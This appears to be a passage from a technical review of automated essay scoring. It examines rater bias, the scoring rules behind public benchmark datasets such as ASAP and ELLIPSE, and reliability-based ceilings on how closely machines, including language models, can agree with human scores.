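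To correct for differences between raters, Uto and Okano (2021), in *Learning Automated Essay Scoring Models Using Item-Response-Theory-Based Scores*, train on essay scores estimated by a rater model instead of raw averages. The ASAP data don't identify the raters, so they had 38 people rescore 1,805 of the essays, with about four raters for each. They then built ten training sets by picking one rating per essay at random. For every type of neural network they tried, training on the model-based scores gave more consistent predictions across the ten sets than training on the raw ratings.

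The design of that experiment favoured the correction, because the researchers had estimated the raters' habits from all the ratings before drawing the ten sets. The experiment also measured consistency, and predictions can be consistent without being accurate.

Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018), in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, removed suspect ratings instead of correcting them. Their 1,840 Brazilian school essays each had one score and a written comment from the rater. They measured subjective language in the comments, such as intensifiers and expressions of sentiment, and dropped the essays whose comments were furthest from the usual pattern. They then tested the machines on ordinary essays and on 50 essays that three expert raters had scored similarly. These are the results for their most accurate machine, a neural network:

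| Share of training essays removed | QWK, ordinary test essays | QWK, expert-scored essays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 0.521 |
| 10% | 0.393 | 0.544 |
| 30% | 0.386 | 0.571 |
| 50% | 0.382 | 0.560 |

An evaluator with only the ordinary test set would have concluded that removing the ratings made the machine worse. This may be because the ordinary test scores contained the same biases, so a machine that had learned them appeared more accurate. The other four types of machine showed the same pattern, but all of them were tested on the same 50 expert-scored essays, which were probably clearer cases than average. A comment's language is also only indirect evidence that the score given with it is biased.

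### Corrected scores in evaluation

Correcting the test scores can change which system ranks highest. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 15 raters' scores for news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. The model T5 had the highest raw average among the machines. After correction for how severe raters were and how much they avoided extreme scores, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

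There are reasons to be cautious about the new ranking. The researchers could not estimate a joint model, so they fitted a separate one to each source, and the 19 sets of measures may not share a common zero. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they evaluated, so a harsh rater would have lowered all the raw averages together. Differences in severity alone therefore seem unlikely to explain such a large change. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept.

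Bannò and colleagues used fair averages as reference scores for the 140 ICNALE essays, based on the 12 raters they had selected for consistency. They compared human scores with these references in two ways. First, they correlated each rater's scores for all the essays with the references and averaged the 12 correlations. Second, they imitated ordinary marking by picking one of the 12 raters at random for each essay and comparing the resulting set of scores with the references.

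| Score | Rank correlation, average rater | Rank correlation, randomly assigned rater |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 0.788 | 0.775 |
| Complexity | 0.770 | 0.737 |
| Involvement | 0.692 | 0.644 |

Random assignment gives lower figures partly because differences in severity affect the ranking. The figures in both columns somewhat overestimate one rater's accuracy, because each rating helped to produce the fair average it was compared with.

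The Rasch correction itself did not affect these rankings. When every rater scores every essay, no essay has a harsher panel than another, so fair averages put the essays in the same order as plain averages of the same ratings. The correction changes rankings only when essays have different raters, as they do in most testing programmes.

### Missing identities and shared severity

Most public essay datasets don't identify the raters, so researchers can't use them to fit any of these models. Columns labeled "first rater" and "second rater" don't solve the problem, because each may contain scores from dozens of people. If a dataset's publisher replaced names with arbitrary codes, researchers could estimate each rater's severity without learning who the raters were.

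Even with complete records, analysts can't use the ratings to detect severity that all the raters share. If every rater became one logit harsher and every essay one logit better, the many-facet model would predict exactly the same scores. Analysts usually set the average severity to zero, which Winsteps describes as assuming that the raters' average is at the required standard. A fair average therefore corrects for a rater's severity only relative to the other raters in the analysis.

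The Council of Europe chapter suggests using benchmark ratings to correct a whole group of raters that is too harsh or too lenient. If the raters score some essays that already have expert scores, the analyst can set the zero point by the experts' standard instead of the raters' average. This helps only if the experts' standard is right, and it corrects only the group's overall severity, not preferences that experts and raters share.

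## How public essay benchmarks build their reference scores

Most research on automated essay scoring relies on a few public datasets, and researchers usually take the published score as the reference. The rule for producing that score differs between datasets and, in the most widely used one, between sets of essays.

### The ASAP essays

In 2012 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation sponsored the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition to test how closely machines could match human scores. Students in grades 7, 8 and 10 had written the essays for state examinations in six US states. There were 22,029 essays in eight sets, according to *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024), a response to the study that announced the results for commercial scoring engines.

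Researchers rarely have all of these. The organisers published about 60% of the essays with their scores and kept the rest for testing. Shin (2018) notes that they originally released only the training portion. In most papers, "the ASAP dataset" therefore means 12,978 essays. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) still uses them, training and testing five times on different splits. Other papers divide them differently, so two results on ASAP may come from different test essays.

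In the table below, the essay counts and lengths come from Latifi (2016) and the scoring rules from Perelman. The last column shows the agreement between the two raters, which Uto calculated for each set.

| Set | Task | Essays | Average words | Final score | Range | QWK between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasive letter to a newspaper | 1,783 | 366 | Sum of the two ratings if equal or adjacent, otherwise adjudicated | 2–12 | 0.72 |
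| 2 | Persuasive essay on library censorship | 1,800 | 381 | First rater's score, on each of two traits | 1–6 and 1–4 | 0.81 (first trait) |
| 3 | How the setting affects a cyclist | 1,726 | 108 | Higher rating | 0–3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | Why a story ends as it does | 1,772 | 95 | Higher rating | 0–3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | The mood of a memoir | 1,805 | 122 | Higher rating | 0–4 | 0.75 |
| 6 | Obstacles to docking airships on a skyscraper | 1,800 | 153 | Higher rating | 0–4 | 0.78 |
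| 7 | Expository piece | 1,569 | 171 | Sum, however far apart the ratings are | 0–24 | 0.72 |
| 8 | Story about laughter | 723 | 622 | Sum, with a third reader for some essays | 0–60 | 0.63 |

Under these rules, the final score is the higher of two ratings for 55% of the released essays, a sum for 31%, and one rater's score for 14%.

The same 55% are short answers about a text the student has just read. In sets 3 and 4, the top score goes to responses that show an understanding of the text's complexities, and the training materials for sets 5 and 6 describe those sets as reading tests. Perelman objects that the raters of these four sets were not scoring writing ability. A machine that matches their scores is therefore matching judgements of reading comprehension.

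Latifi calls the ASAP raters experienced, while *DREsS* (2024), the paper behind a later dataset, calls them non-experts. The ASAP documentation also leaves unclear whether the two raters were a fixed pair or came from a pool. Uto therefore estimated reliability both ways, and the results differed by less than 0.0001 in every set. This small difference shows only that the "first rater" and "second rater" columns have almost the same average. If each column mixes the scores of many people, differences between harsh and lenient raters could cancel out within it.

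### One dataset, several accounts of its rules

Later papers often simplify the rules. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) describes the final score as the sum of the individual graders' scores. This can't be right for set 3, where the individual and final scores both range from 0 to 3.

Uto describes the final score in sets 2 to 6 as either the lower or the higher of the two ratings. This description fits any rule that picks one of the two, including the rule Perelman reports for set 2, in which the first rater's score is always the final score and the second rating is used only to check reliability.

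The published figures for set 2 support Perelman. On the first trait, the second rater's score matched the final score on 76% of the test essays and differed on 24%. If the final score were always the higher rating, it would be at least one point above the second rater's score on that 24%, so its average would be at least 0.24 higher. If it were always the lower rating, its average would be at least 0.24 lower. The actual averages are 3.41 and 3.39, a difference of 0.02.

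Set 2's final scores are therefore no more reliable than a single rating, even though two people read every essay. The raters' scores on the first trait correlated at 0.80 in the test set, so about 20% of the variance in the final scores is error. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the two ratings would have reduced this to 11%.

Accounts differ on how many people read each essay in set 8. Shin describes the set as scored by three raters, but Perelman reports a third reader for only 17.7% of the scores, apparently chosen at random. If Perelman is right, the final scores in this set vary in precision.

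### Third rater or higher rating in sets 3 and 4

Accounts conflict on how disagreements between raters were resolved in sets 3 and 4. Mark Shermis, the lead author of the study that Perelman criticises, reports that a third rater settled them, while Perelman reports that the higher rating became the final score. The published results for the test essays are enough to check which account is right, because the two procedures would produce different patterns of scores.

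| | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Set 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater matches final score | 89% | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| Second rater matches final score | 83% | 89% | 79% | 81% |
| Raters match each other | 72% | 76% | 59% | 63% |
| First rater's average | 1.79 | 1.38 | 2.31 | 2.57 |
| Second rater's average | 1.73 | 1.40 | 2.35 | 2.58 |
| Average final score | 1.90 | 1.51 | 2.51 | 2.75 |
| Average final score if the higher rating always counts | 1.90 | 1.51 | 2.54 | 2.76 |

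In set 3, the two raters agree on 72% of essays. One matches the final score on 89% of essays, and the other on 83%. If the final score is always one of the two ratings, both raters match it where they agree, and exactly one matches it on the other 28%. Their match rates should then add up to 72 + 72 + 28 = 172%, which they do. This rules out a third rater who often gave a score of their own, but not one who always chose one of the two original ratings.

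The published average score of 1.90 matches what would result from choosing the higher rating whenever the two raters disagreed. When two ratings are one point apart, the higher one is half a point above their mean. The raters disagreed on 28% of the essays, so choosing the higher rating every time should raise the average by 0.14, from 1.76 to 1.90. A third rater who sided equally often with the higher and the lower rating would have left the average at 1.76.

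The match rates also imply that, under Perelman's rule, the first rater gave the higher score on 89 − 72 = 17% of the essays and the second on 83 − 72 = 11%. The first rater's average should therefore be 0.06 higher, and it is. Set 4 passes the same three tests.

Perelman reached this conclusion from the other part of the data, the training essays. The descriptions of sets 3 and 4 that came with the data do not mention the higher-rating rule, but the final scores of the training essays always followed it. The two ratings of each training essay never differed by more than one point, and none had a third rating. Both accounts could be partly right if the states had planned to use a third rater for larger gaps but never needed one.

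Sets 5 and 6 fit the rule closely but not perfectly. In set 5 the match rates add up to 156%, three points short of the 159% the rule predicts, and rounding can't explain the whole gap. A few essays must have a final score that neither rater gave. Perelman found two such essays in set 5, both with ratings more than one point apart, and thinks their final scores probably came from adjudication.

### What choosing the higher rating does to the scores

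The higher-rating rule adds an average of 0.14 points in set 3, but the increase isn't the same for every essay. Suppose each rater independently gives an essay a 3 with probability $p$ and a 2 otherwise, so that its true score is $2 + p$. The higher rating is a 2 only if both raters give a 2, so its expected value is

$$2 + 1 - (1-p)^2 = 2 + p + p(1-p).$$

The essay's final score is therefore too high by $p(1-p)$ on average. The error is zero for an essay that every rater would give the same score and reaches a quarter of a point for one exactly on the borderline between two scores, so subtracting a constant from all the scores won't correct it.

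The rule also wastes most of the benefit of the second reading. If essays are spread evenly between the two levels, the mean squared distance from the true score works out as follows:

| Final score | Mean squared error | After subtracting the average bias |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Higher of two ratings | 0.167 | 0.139 |
| Mean of two ratings | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The higher of two ratings is, on average, no closer to the true score than a single rating. It is slightly closer once the average bias is removed from both, which is the comparison that matters for a correlation.

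A state may have good reasons to use this rule. It gives students the benefit of the doubt, and on a scale of only four points the alternative of rounding would also move many scores. But a researcher who uses the scores as a reference has to treat that generosity as part of what the machine is predicting. (Perelman's main complaint, that this gave machines an unfair advantage over the human raters in 2012, belongs with the comparison of machines and raters in a later section.)

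### How the rule can change which machine wins

The rule can also change the order of two machines. Take the ten essays, A to J, from the first section, and suppose that two machines both predict the average of the raters' scores exactly. They can report only whole numbers, so one rounds halves up and the other rounds halves down. This table gives their QWK under each of ASAP's rules, with the machines' scores doubled for comparison with the sum:

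| Reference score | Machine that rounds up | Machine that rounds down |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of both ratings (as in sets 1, 7 and 8) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| First rater's score (as in set 2) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Higher rating (as in sets 3 to 6) | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The two machines are equally accurate against the sum, but each does better than the other under one of the remaining rules. Real systems learn from scores made by the same rule as the test scores, so they can adapt to it. A language model that scores essays from the rubric alone can't, and its results on sets 3 to 6 will be worse if it gives lower scores than the rule does.

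Many studies report one QWK averaged over all eight sets, which mixes these three kinds of reference score. Some also replace the published scores. Uto, for example, used the mean of the two ratings for sets 2 to 6 and a plain sum for set 8, because the theory being tested applies only to means and sums. The NPCR system, whose results Uto quotes for comparison, appears to have used the published final scores. Uto warns that the two sets of results are not strictly comparable, although both are for ASAP.

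### ASAP++ and DREsS

Most ASAP essays have only one overall score. ASAP++ added scores for separate traits, such as content and organisation, to sets 1 to 6. According to *DREsS*, a single annotator scored most of these essays, and the annotators were non-experts, some of them non-native speakers of English. With one rating per essay, nobody can measure how closely two ASAP++ annotators would have agreed, so a machine's low score could come from its own errors or the annotator's.

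DREsS is a dataset of essays in English as a foreign language, with scores for content, organisation and language. The scores in its three parts were produced in very different ways. Experts in English education scored the first part, about 2,300 essays by undergraduates. The second part takes scores from older datasets, including ASAP, and converts them to the same scale. The third consists of about 40,000 synthetic samples, which the researchers made by corrupting essays. No rater read those samples, so there is no rater error to estimate.

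Converting scores to a common scale doesn't make them equally reliable. A content score of 4 may come from an education expert in one part of the dataset and from a single annotator in another. The release page, *Dataset for Rubric-based Essay Scoring*, lists a column for the original source of each essay in the second part, so users can separate the older datasets. It also lists scores for each essay, but no columns for individual raters.

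*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) left out the synthetic samples to focus on real student writing. Including them would partly test whether a machine can detect corruptions that researchers had introduced.

### PERSUADE and ASAP 2.0

Two newer American collections are much larger than ASAP. PERSUADE, which The Learning Agency has used in competitions, has more than 25,000 argumentative essays by middle- and high-school students on 15 prompts. It includes overall scores based on a public rubric, as well as labels for the parts of each argument, such as claims, evidence and rebuttals, and for how effective they are.

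PERSUADE also includes demographic information, which the ASAP organisers withheld. One of The Learning Agency's competitions used it to judge entries on fairness as well as accuracy, comparing results by race or ethnicity, economic background and whether students were still learning English. This comparison can identify groups for whom a machine's scores differ from the human scores, but not groups that the human raters themselves scored too harshly, because a machine that copied their harshness would appear accurate.

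ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 essays, with 17,307 for training and 7,421 for testing. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* describes each essay as having a single whole-number score from 1 to 6. This single scale is simpler than ASAP's eight and lets researchers compare results across prompts.

When two raters differ by one point, their average falls halfway between two whole numbers, so a whole-number score has to round it up or down. If raters are one point apart on 30% of essays, always choosing the higher rating gives an average 0.3 points above always choosing the lower one. A user who has only the final scores can't tell where in that range their average falls.

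### ELLIPSE

Of the public datasets, ELLIPSE, the collection of learner essays from the first section, documents its ratings best. Its 6,482 essays have scores for cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions on a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Two of the 26 raters, chosen at random, scored each essay, and the dataset includes both raters' scores. The random assignment matches the classical model's assumption that raters come from a pool, which researchers using ASAP have to take on trust.

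Publishing both scores makes the low agreement visible. On the 2,571 test essays, Uto found these QWK values between the two raters:

| Trait | QWK between raters |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.52 |
| Conventions | 0.51 |
| Cohesion | 0.50 |
| Syntax | 0.50 |
| Phraseology | 0.50 |
| Vocabulary | 0.47 |

Rater agreement on grammar and cohesion differs by only 0.02, even though grammar has errors to count. All six ELLIPSE figures are below the lowest for any ASAP set, but this doesn't prove that the ELLIPSE raters were less careful. ASAP's essays were written for different tasks and scored on different scales, and agreement would be lower for a group of learners at similar levels even if the raters' errors were no larger.

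Uto averaged the two ratings to make the reference score. Another researcher could use the same data to test a machine against each rater separately, or to see whether it does worse on essays where the raters disagreed. Studies that use this data don't always share a test set. In the study of a system called MTAA, the official training and test essays were merged and divided again, so its results and Uto's come from different test sets.

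### What a user can't recover from the final score

The amount of information lost depends partly on the rule for combining ratings. In ASAP's set 1, unless an essay was adjudicated, the final score is the sum of two equal or adjacent ratings, so a total of 7 must come from a 3 and a 4. An even total therefore means that the raters agreed, and an odd total means that they differed by one point. Someone without the individual ratings could still estimate how often the raters agreed by counting the even totals.

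The higher-rating rule doesn't allow this. A final score of 2 in set 3 may come from two 2s or from a 1 and a 2. A dataset whose raters agreed on every essay could therefore have exactly the same final scores as one whose raters agreed on 72% of them, even though the second would have a good deal of visible rater error and the first none.

Averaging raters' scores also hides their disagreement. Gaudeau (2025) argues that a single "gold-standard" label ignores genuine differences between examiners. Suppose one essay receives two 3s and another receives a 2 and a 4, so both average 3. A machine that gives each essay a 4 gets the same penalty for both, even though it disagrees with both raters of the first and agrees with one rater of the second.

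Without the original ratings, a user also can't replace a poor rule with a better one. Uto could recompute the reference scores for sets 2 to 6 as means only because the ASAP release includes both raters' scores. If it had contained only the final scores, nobody could have removed the bias in sets 3 to 6 or checked the conflicting accounts of how it arose.

Information can also be lost after a dataset is published. A benchmark site from the University of North Texas packages many datasets in a common format, and for ASAP, developers submit only an essay number and a predicted final score. This makes systems easier to compare, but a developer who works only from the leaderboard has no reason to notice that the final score is the sum of the ratings in one set and the higher rating in another.

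Having new raters score a sample of the essays would let us estimate their error, but not the error in the published scores, because the original raters had different training and may have had a different standard. When Uto and Okano had ASAP essays rescored, they in effect made a new dataset from the same essays.

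## How rater disagreement limits the agreement a machine can reach

The reference scores in every dataset described so far contain some rater error. A machine can learn what raters usually reward, but an essay contains no sign that one of its raters was tired or misread a paragraph. Even a perfect machine would therefore not fully agree with the reference scores. Uto works out the highest agreement such a machine could reach, using only the two ratings per essay that most benchmarks have.

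### The theoretical ceiling

Suppose the reference score $Y_i$ is the mean of two ratings. Under the classical model, it equals the true score plus the average of the two errors, so $Y_i = T_i + \bar{\varepsilon}_i$. Now imagine a machine that predicts every true score exactly. The errors are uncorrelated with the true scores, so the covariance between the machine's predictions and the reference scores is just the true-score variance:

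$$r_{\max} = \frac{\text{Cov}(T,\ T + \bar{\varepsilon})}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{\rho_Y}.$$

Here $\rho_Y$ is the reliability of the reference score, $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_Y^2$. Uto calls $\sqrt{\rho_Y}$ the *theoretical ceiling*. If the reference score has a reliability of 0.81, no machine can be expected to correlate with it above 0.90.

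The formula is much older than automated essay scoring. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares language-model judges with workers' ratings, credits it to Charles Spearman's 1904 work. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent meaning, uses the same square root and calls it the "human noise ceiling". Uto applied the formula to essay benchmarks and extended it to QWK.

### The human-like ceiling

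A programme that wants a machine to take the place of one rater doesn't need a perfect machine. Uto's second limit, the *human-like ceiling*, is the agreement expected of a machine whose errors are as large as one rater's. Its prediction is $T_i + \eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ has the same variance as a rater's error and is unrelated to the errors in the reference score. The covariance is still $\sigma_T^2$, but the predictions now vary as much as a single rating does:

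$$r_{\text{HL}} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)(\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_{\bar{\varepsilon}}^2)}} = \sqrt{\rho\,\rho_Y}.$$

In set 1 of the ASAP essays, which consists of persuasive letters, the two raters' QWK is 0.72. The two sets of scores have almost the same average and spread, so this is also a good estimate of $\rho$, the reliability of one rating. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.837 for the sum of the two ratings. The theoretical ceiling is $\sqrt{0.837} = 0.915$, and the human-like ceiling is $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.837} = 0.78$.

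Replacing $\rho$ with the reliability of a panel's mean gives the agreement expected between that panel and the reference score:

| Comparison on set 1 | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| One rater with one other rater | 0.72 |
| One new rater with the sum of the two original ratings | 0.78 |
| Mean of two new raters with that sum | 0.84 |
| Mean of three new raters with that sum | 0.86 |
| Mean of five new raters with that sum | 0.88 |
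| Perfect predictor of true scores with that sum | 0.915 |

A machine that scores 0.75 on this set exceeds human–human agreement but is less accurate than an ordinary rater. A new rater with the same training, who is no better than the original two, would score 0.78. Both scores exceed human–human agreement because they measure agreement with the sum of two ratings, which contains proportionally less error than a single rating.

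A machine above 0.78 has less error than one rater, which is plausible because training averages over thousands of ratings. It may still be less accurate than a small panel. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that ratings by the language model GPT-5 correlated with the group mean more closely than those of 29 of 36 individual raters, but only about as closely as the mean of two raters.

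### From correlation to QWK

Both formulas are for correlations. To convert them to QWK, Uto uses a measure that Lin proposed in 1989, the *concordance correlation coefficient*. *Fiducial Confidence Intervals for Agreement Measures Among Raters* (2025) gives its definition for two sets of scores, $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{CCC} = 1 - \frac{E(A-B)^2}{E_I(A-B)^2},$$

where $E_I$ is the expected value if the two sets were independent. QWK has the same form, with the squared differences counted from a table of whole-number scores. Expanding both squares leads back to the formula in the first section, which lowers the correlation when the two sets differ in mean or spread. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (2026), a review, describes the correlation as measuring precision and the correction for those differences as measuring accuracy. Without such differences, QWK equals the correlation,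 and both ceilings apply to it unchanged.

Matching the spread of human scores matters a great deal for language models not trained on scored essays. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 22 such models score essays from ASAP 2.0. Among the 18 that anyone can download and run, the median model's scores had only 0.62 times the spread of the human scores. Even if the human and machine averages were equal, QWK would be 0.90 times the correlation, so a correlation of 0.60 would give a QWK of 0.54.

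A perfect predictor has a milder version of the same problem, because true scores vary less than reference scores. If it reports the true scores unstretched, its QWK is $2\rho_Y/(1+\rho_Y)$, which is 0.912 on set 1, where the ceiling is 0.915. On ELLIPSE, where the reference scores are less reliable, its QWK is about 0.80 and the ceiling is 0.82. To reach the ceiling, the predictor would have to stretch its scores away from the average by 9% on set 1 and 23% on ELLIPSE, which would make them worse estimates of the true scores. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) similarly proves that, for linear models, the predictions that maximise QWK are those that minimise squared error, stretched until QWK equals the correlation.

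### Uto's simulation

Uto tested the formulas on simulated essays whose true scores were known. Each trial had 1,000 responses with whole-number true scores from 0 to 10. Two simulated raters added random errors to these scores, then rounded the results and kept them within the scale. The reference score was the rounded mean of the two ratings. Uto ran 100 trials at each of five error sizes and averaged the results:

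| Standard deviation of rater error | QWK between two raters | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling | Actual QWK of a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.749 | 0.901 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.482 | 0.563 | 0.806 | 0.797 |

The theoretical ceiling was consistently about 0.01 too high, probably because the reference score was rounded and the means and spreads differed slightly. In a second test, with error sizes drawn at random, the conversion from correlation to QWK was off by 0.005 on average.

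In the last row, two raters with large errors agree at only 0.48, but a perfect machine would reach 0.80. Human–human agreement can therefore be a misleading limit for machines. As rater error grows, human–human agreement falls much faster than the theoretical ceiling, because both scores in a human–human comparison contain a full rater's error.

Uto generated the simulated rater errors independently and with equal variance, as the classical model assumes. The simulation therefore shows that the formulas work under those assumptions, but it can't show that real raters meet them. The simulation's 11-point scale also suits the approximation better than the four-point scales of ASAP's sets 3 and 4, and Uto leaves very coarse scales and highly skewed scores for future work.

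### Machines beside the ceilings

Uto calculated both ceilings for every ASAP set. The table compares them with the agreement reached by three machines: a standard scoring system that Uto built on the language model BERT, the 2022 system NPCR, and the 9-billion-parameter language model that *Beyond Score Prediction* trained to score essays and write feedback.

| ASAP set | Two raters | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling | BERT | NPCR (2022) | Language model (2026) |
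|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.721 | 0.777 | 0.915 | 0.803 | 0.856 | 0.839 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.855 | 0.947 | 0.698 | 0.750 | 0.734 |
| 3 | 0.769 | 0.818 | 0.932 | 0.647 | 0.756 | 0.735 |
| 4 | 0.851 | 0.885 | 0.959 | 0.764 | 0.851 | 0.829 |
| 5 | 0.753 | 0.804 | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.847 | 0.820 |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.824 | 0.935 | 0.777 | 0.858 | 0.837 |
| 7 | 0.721 | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.838 | 0.853 |
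| 8 | 0.629 | 0.697 | 0.879 | 0.723 | 0.779 | 0.775 |
| Average | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.752 | 0.817 | 0.803 |

On average, the two stronger machines seem about as accurate as one rater, but their results on every individual set differ from that average. Both are above the human-like ceiling on five sets and well below it on sets 2 and 3. Judging QWK against each set's ceiling can also reverse a comparison between sets. BERT has a higher QWK on set 4 than on set 8, yet it falls 0.12 short of the human-like ceiling on set 4 and exceeds it on set 8.

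Training on scored essays makes a large difference. *Beyond Score Prediction* tested two recent language models with a plain prompt and no such training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.430 and Qwen3.7-Max averaged 0.446. The best alternative prompt raised Qwen3.7-Max to 0.506, still far below the agreement between two raters.

On ELLIPSE, the average QWK over the six traits is 0.501 between two raters, 0.577 for the human-like ceiling and 0.816 for the theoretical ceiling. BERT averaged 0.538, which is above the agreement between two raters but below the human-like ceiling, so it was less accurate than one rater. The MTAA system averaged 0.685 on a different split of the essays. These QWKs are lower than those on ASAP, but most of the difference comes from the reference scores.

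Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, trained six models on ASAP 2.0 and tested them on 7,421 essays. The models' QWKs ranged from 0.784 to 0.798, and they report that all six surpassed the human–human figure of 0.745. If the reference score is the mean of two human ratings, a human rater would reach a QWK of about 0.80 against it, so the best model only matched one rater. If the reference is a single rater's score, another rater would reach 0.745, and all six models did better than that. Which case applies depends on how the dataset's publishers produced its single whole-number score.

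A ceiling for a whole test set doesn't apply to parts of it. The best of the six models had a QWK of 0.81 on grade 10 essays and 0.66 on grade 8 essays. The model may be worse at scoring younger students, or the grade 8 essays may vary less in quality, which would lower the ceilings as well as the model's QWK. Knowing the human–human agreement for each grade would help to separate these explanations.

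### If raters' errors are not independent

Both ceilings are too high if the two raters influence each other, because the formulas then count some of their error as true-score variance. Suppose that 0.05 of the 0.72 correlation on set 1 came from raters copying or discussing each other's scores. The theoretical ceiling would then be 0.88 instead of 0.915. (Preferences that the whole pool of raters shares are a different problem, since they are part of the true score by definition.)

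ELLIPSE may have this problem. In *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus*, Crossley, Tian and colleagues report that raters whose scores differed by more than one point discussed the essay and could change their scores. The researchers then fitted a many-facet Rasch model and removed 2,408 of the 8,890 essays because their ratings fitted it badly. The ceilings for ELLIPSE therefore describe only the remaining essays, whereas a machine scoring new work would also have to score essays like those removed.

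The published figures don't show that the discussions raised agreement. Crossley and colleagues report kappas from 0.52 to 0.60 before any discussion, and Uto's QWKs for the released scores are a little lower, at 0.47 to 0.52. The two sets cover different essays and may use different versions of kappa, so we can't tell from them how much the discussions mattered.

The ELLIPSE raters also differed widely in severity, from −1.21 to 1.67 logits. The ceilings still hold, because when raters are assigned at random, a machine can't predict from an essay how severe its rater was. Differences in severity therefore act as error, and Uto's one-way intraclass correlation treats them as error.

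### If some raters make larger errors than others

The theoretical ceiling holds even if the raters aren't equally accurate. The error variance of a two-rater mean is a quarter of the sum of the raters' error variances, and the one-way intraclass correlation estimates that sum correctly even when the two variances differ.

The human-like ceiling is more sensitive because it describes a rater with average error variance, and there may be few such raters. On set 1, a rater with half the average error variance would agree with the reference score at 0.84, and one with 1.5 times the average at 0.73. A machine at the ceiling of 0.78 would be worse than the first rater and better than the second.

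Uehara compared the formula with the 80-rater archive of English speech. For fluency, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between one rater's scores and the panel's mean, close to the measured average of 0.62. But the median rater's correlation was 0.73, so a machine at 0.65 would exceed the human-like ceiling and still be less accurate than most of the raters.

### If the reference score is not a mean or a sum

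Uto's derivation requires the reference score to be the mean or sum of the ratings. The ceilings in the table therefore apply to the ASAP scores that Uto rebuilt this way, while most studies use the published scores.

Set 2's published score has the reliability of a single rating, 0.814, so the theoretical ceiling falls from 0.947 to $\sqrt{0.814} = 0.90$. The human-like ceiling becomes $\sqrt{0.814 \times 0.814} = 0.814$. In this one case, human–human agreement is the right target for a machine meant to replace one rater.

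For sets 3 to 6, the published score is the higher of the two ratings. If rater errors follow a normal curve, the higher rating has 68% of a single rating's error variance after subtracting its average bias, compared with 50% for the mean of the two. Using the higher rating instead of the mean lowers the theoretical ceiling for set 3 from 0.93 to about 0.91 and the human-like ceiling from 0.82 to about 0.80. These figures are rough because errors on a four-point scale don't fit a normal curve well.

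With these adjusted values, and with sets 1, 7 and 8 unchanged, the average human-like ceiling for the published scores is about 0.79. *Beyond Score Prediction*, which appears to use the published scores, describes its average of 0.803 as close to Uto's 0.805. Against the adjusted ceiling, its model is slightly above the level of one rater on average, but both it and NPCR are below that level on sets 2, 3 and 4.

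### Small gaps on a leaderboard

A QWK calculated from a sample of essays would be somewhat different on another sample. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* notes that Fisher's transformation, a standard method for correlations, also gives confidence intervals for Lin's coefficient. As a rough guide, the 95% margin of error for a correlation $r$ on $n$ essays is

$$\pm\,\frac{1.96\,(1 - r^2)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

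This is ±0.017 for a machine that scores 0.80 on the 1,783 essays of set 1, and ±0.032 for one that scores 0.75 on the 723 essays of set 8.

A *paired bootstrap* is a better way to compare two machines that score the same essays. The evaluator randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the test set, with repeats allowed, and calculates the difference between the machines' QWKs on that sample. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference varies. The interval for the difference is usually narrower than the machines' separate margins suggest, because an unusual batch of essays tends to affect both machines.

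Rangel and Davalos compared models in this way on 1,000 essays. The best downloadable model, GLM-5.2, had a QWK of 0.604 and Gemma-4-31B had 0.578. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.007 to 0.061, so even a gap of 0.026 was compatible with no difference. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of essays, so distinguishing a gap of 0.01 between two models like these would take about 12,000 essays, or fewer at higher levels of agreement.

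Small test sets give little basis for ranking models. Rangel and Davalos tested four commercial models on only 50 essays, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0.748. That is nearly identical to the agreement between human raters on the dataset, but the interval runs from 0.588 to 0.853, so the model could be much worse than a single rater or better than one.

Choosing the highest of many scores also tends to select a lucky one. Suppose 20 equally accurate machines have an expected QWK of 0.80 on set 1, and they share half of the sampling variance because they score the same essays. The top machine would still score about 0.01 above the average. Training adds further variation, since the same system can give different results when a developer retrains it from a different random start.

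The ceilings are also estimates. On set 1, the human–human agreement of 0.72 has a margin of error of about ±0.02, which puts the human-like ceiling between 0.76 and 0.80 and the theoretical ceiling between 0.91 and 0.92. Uto reports no intervals for the ceilings but suggests using the bootstrap to add them.

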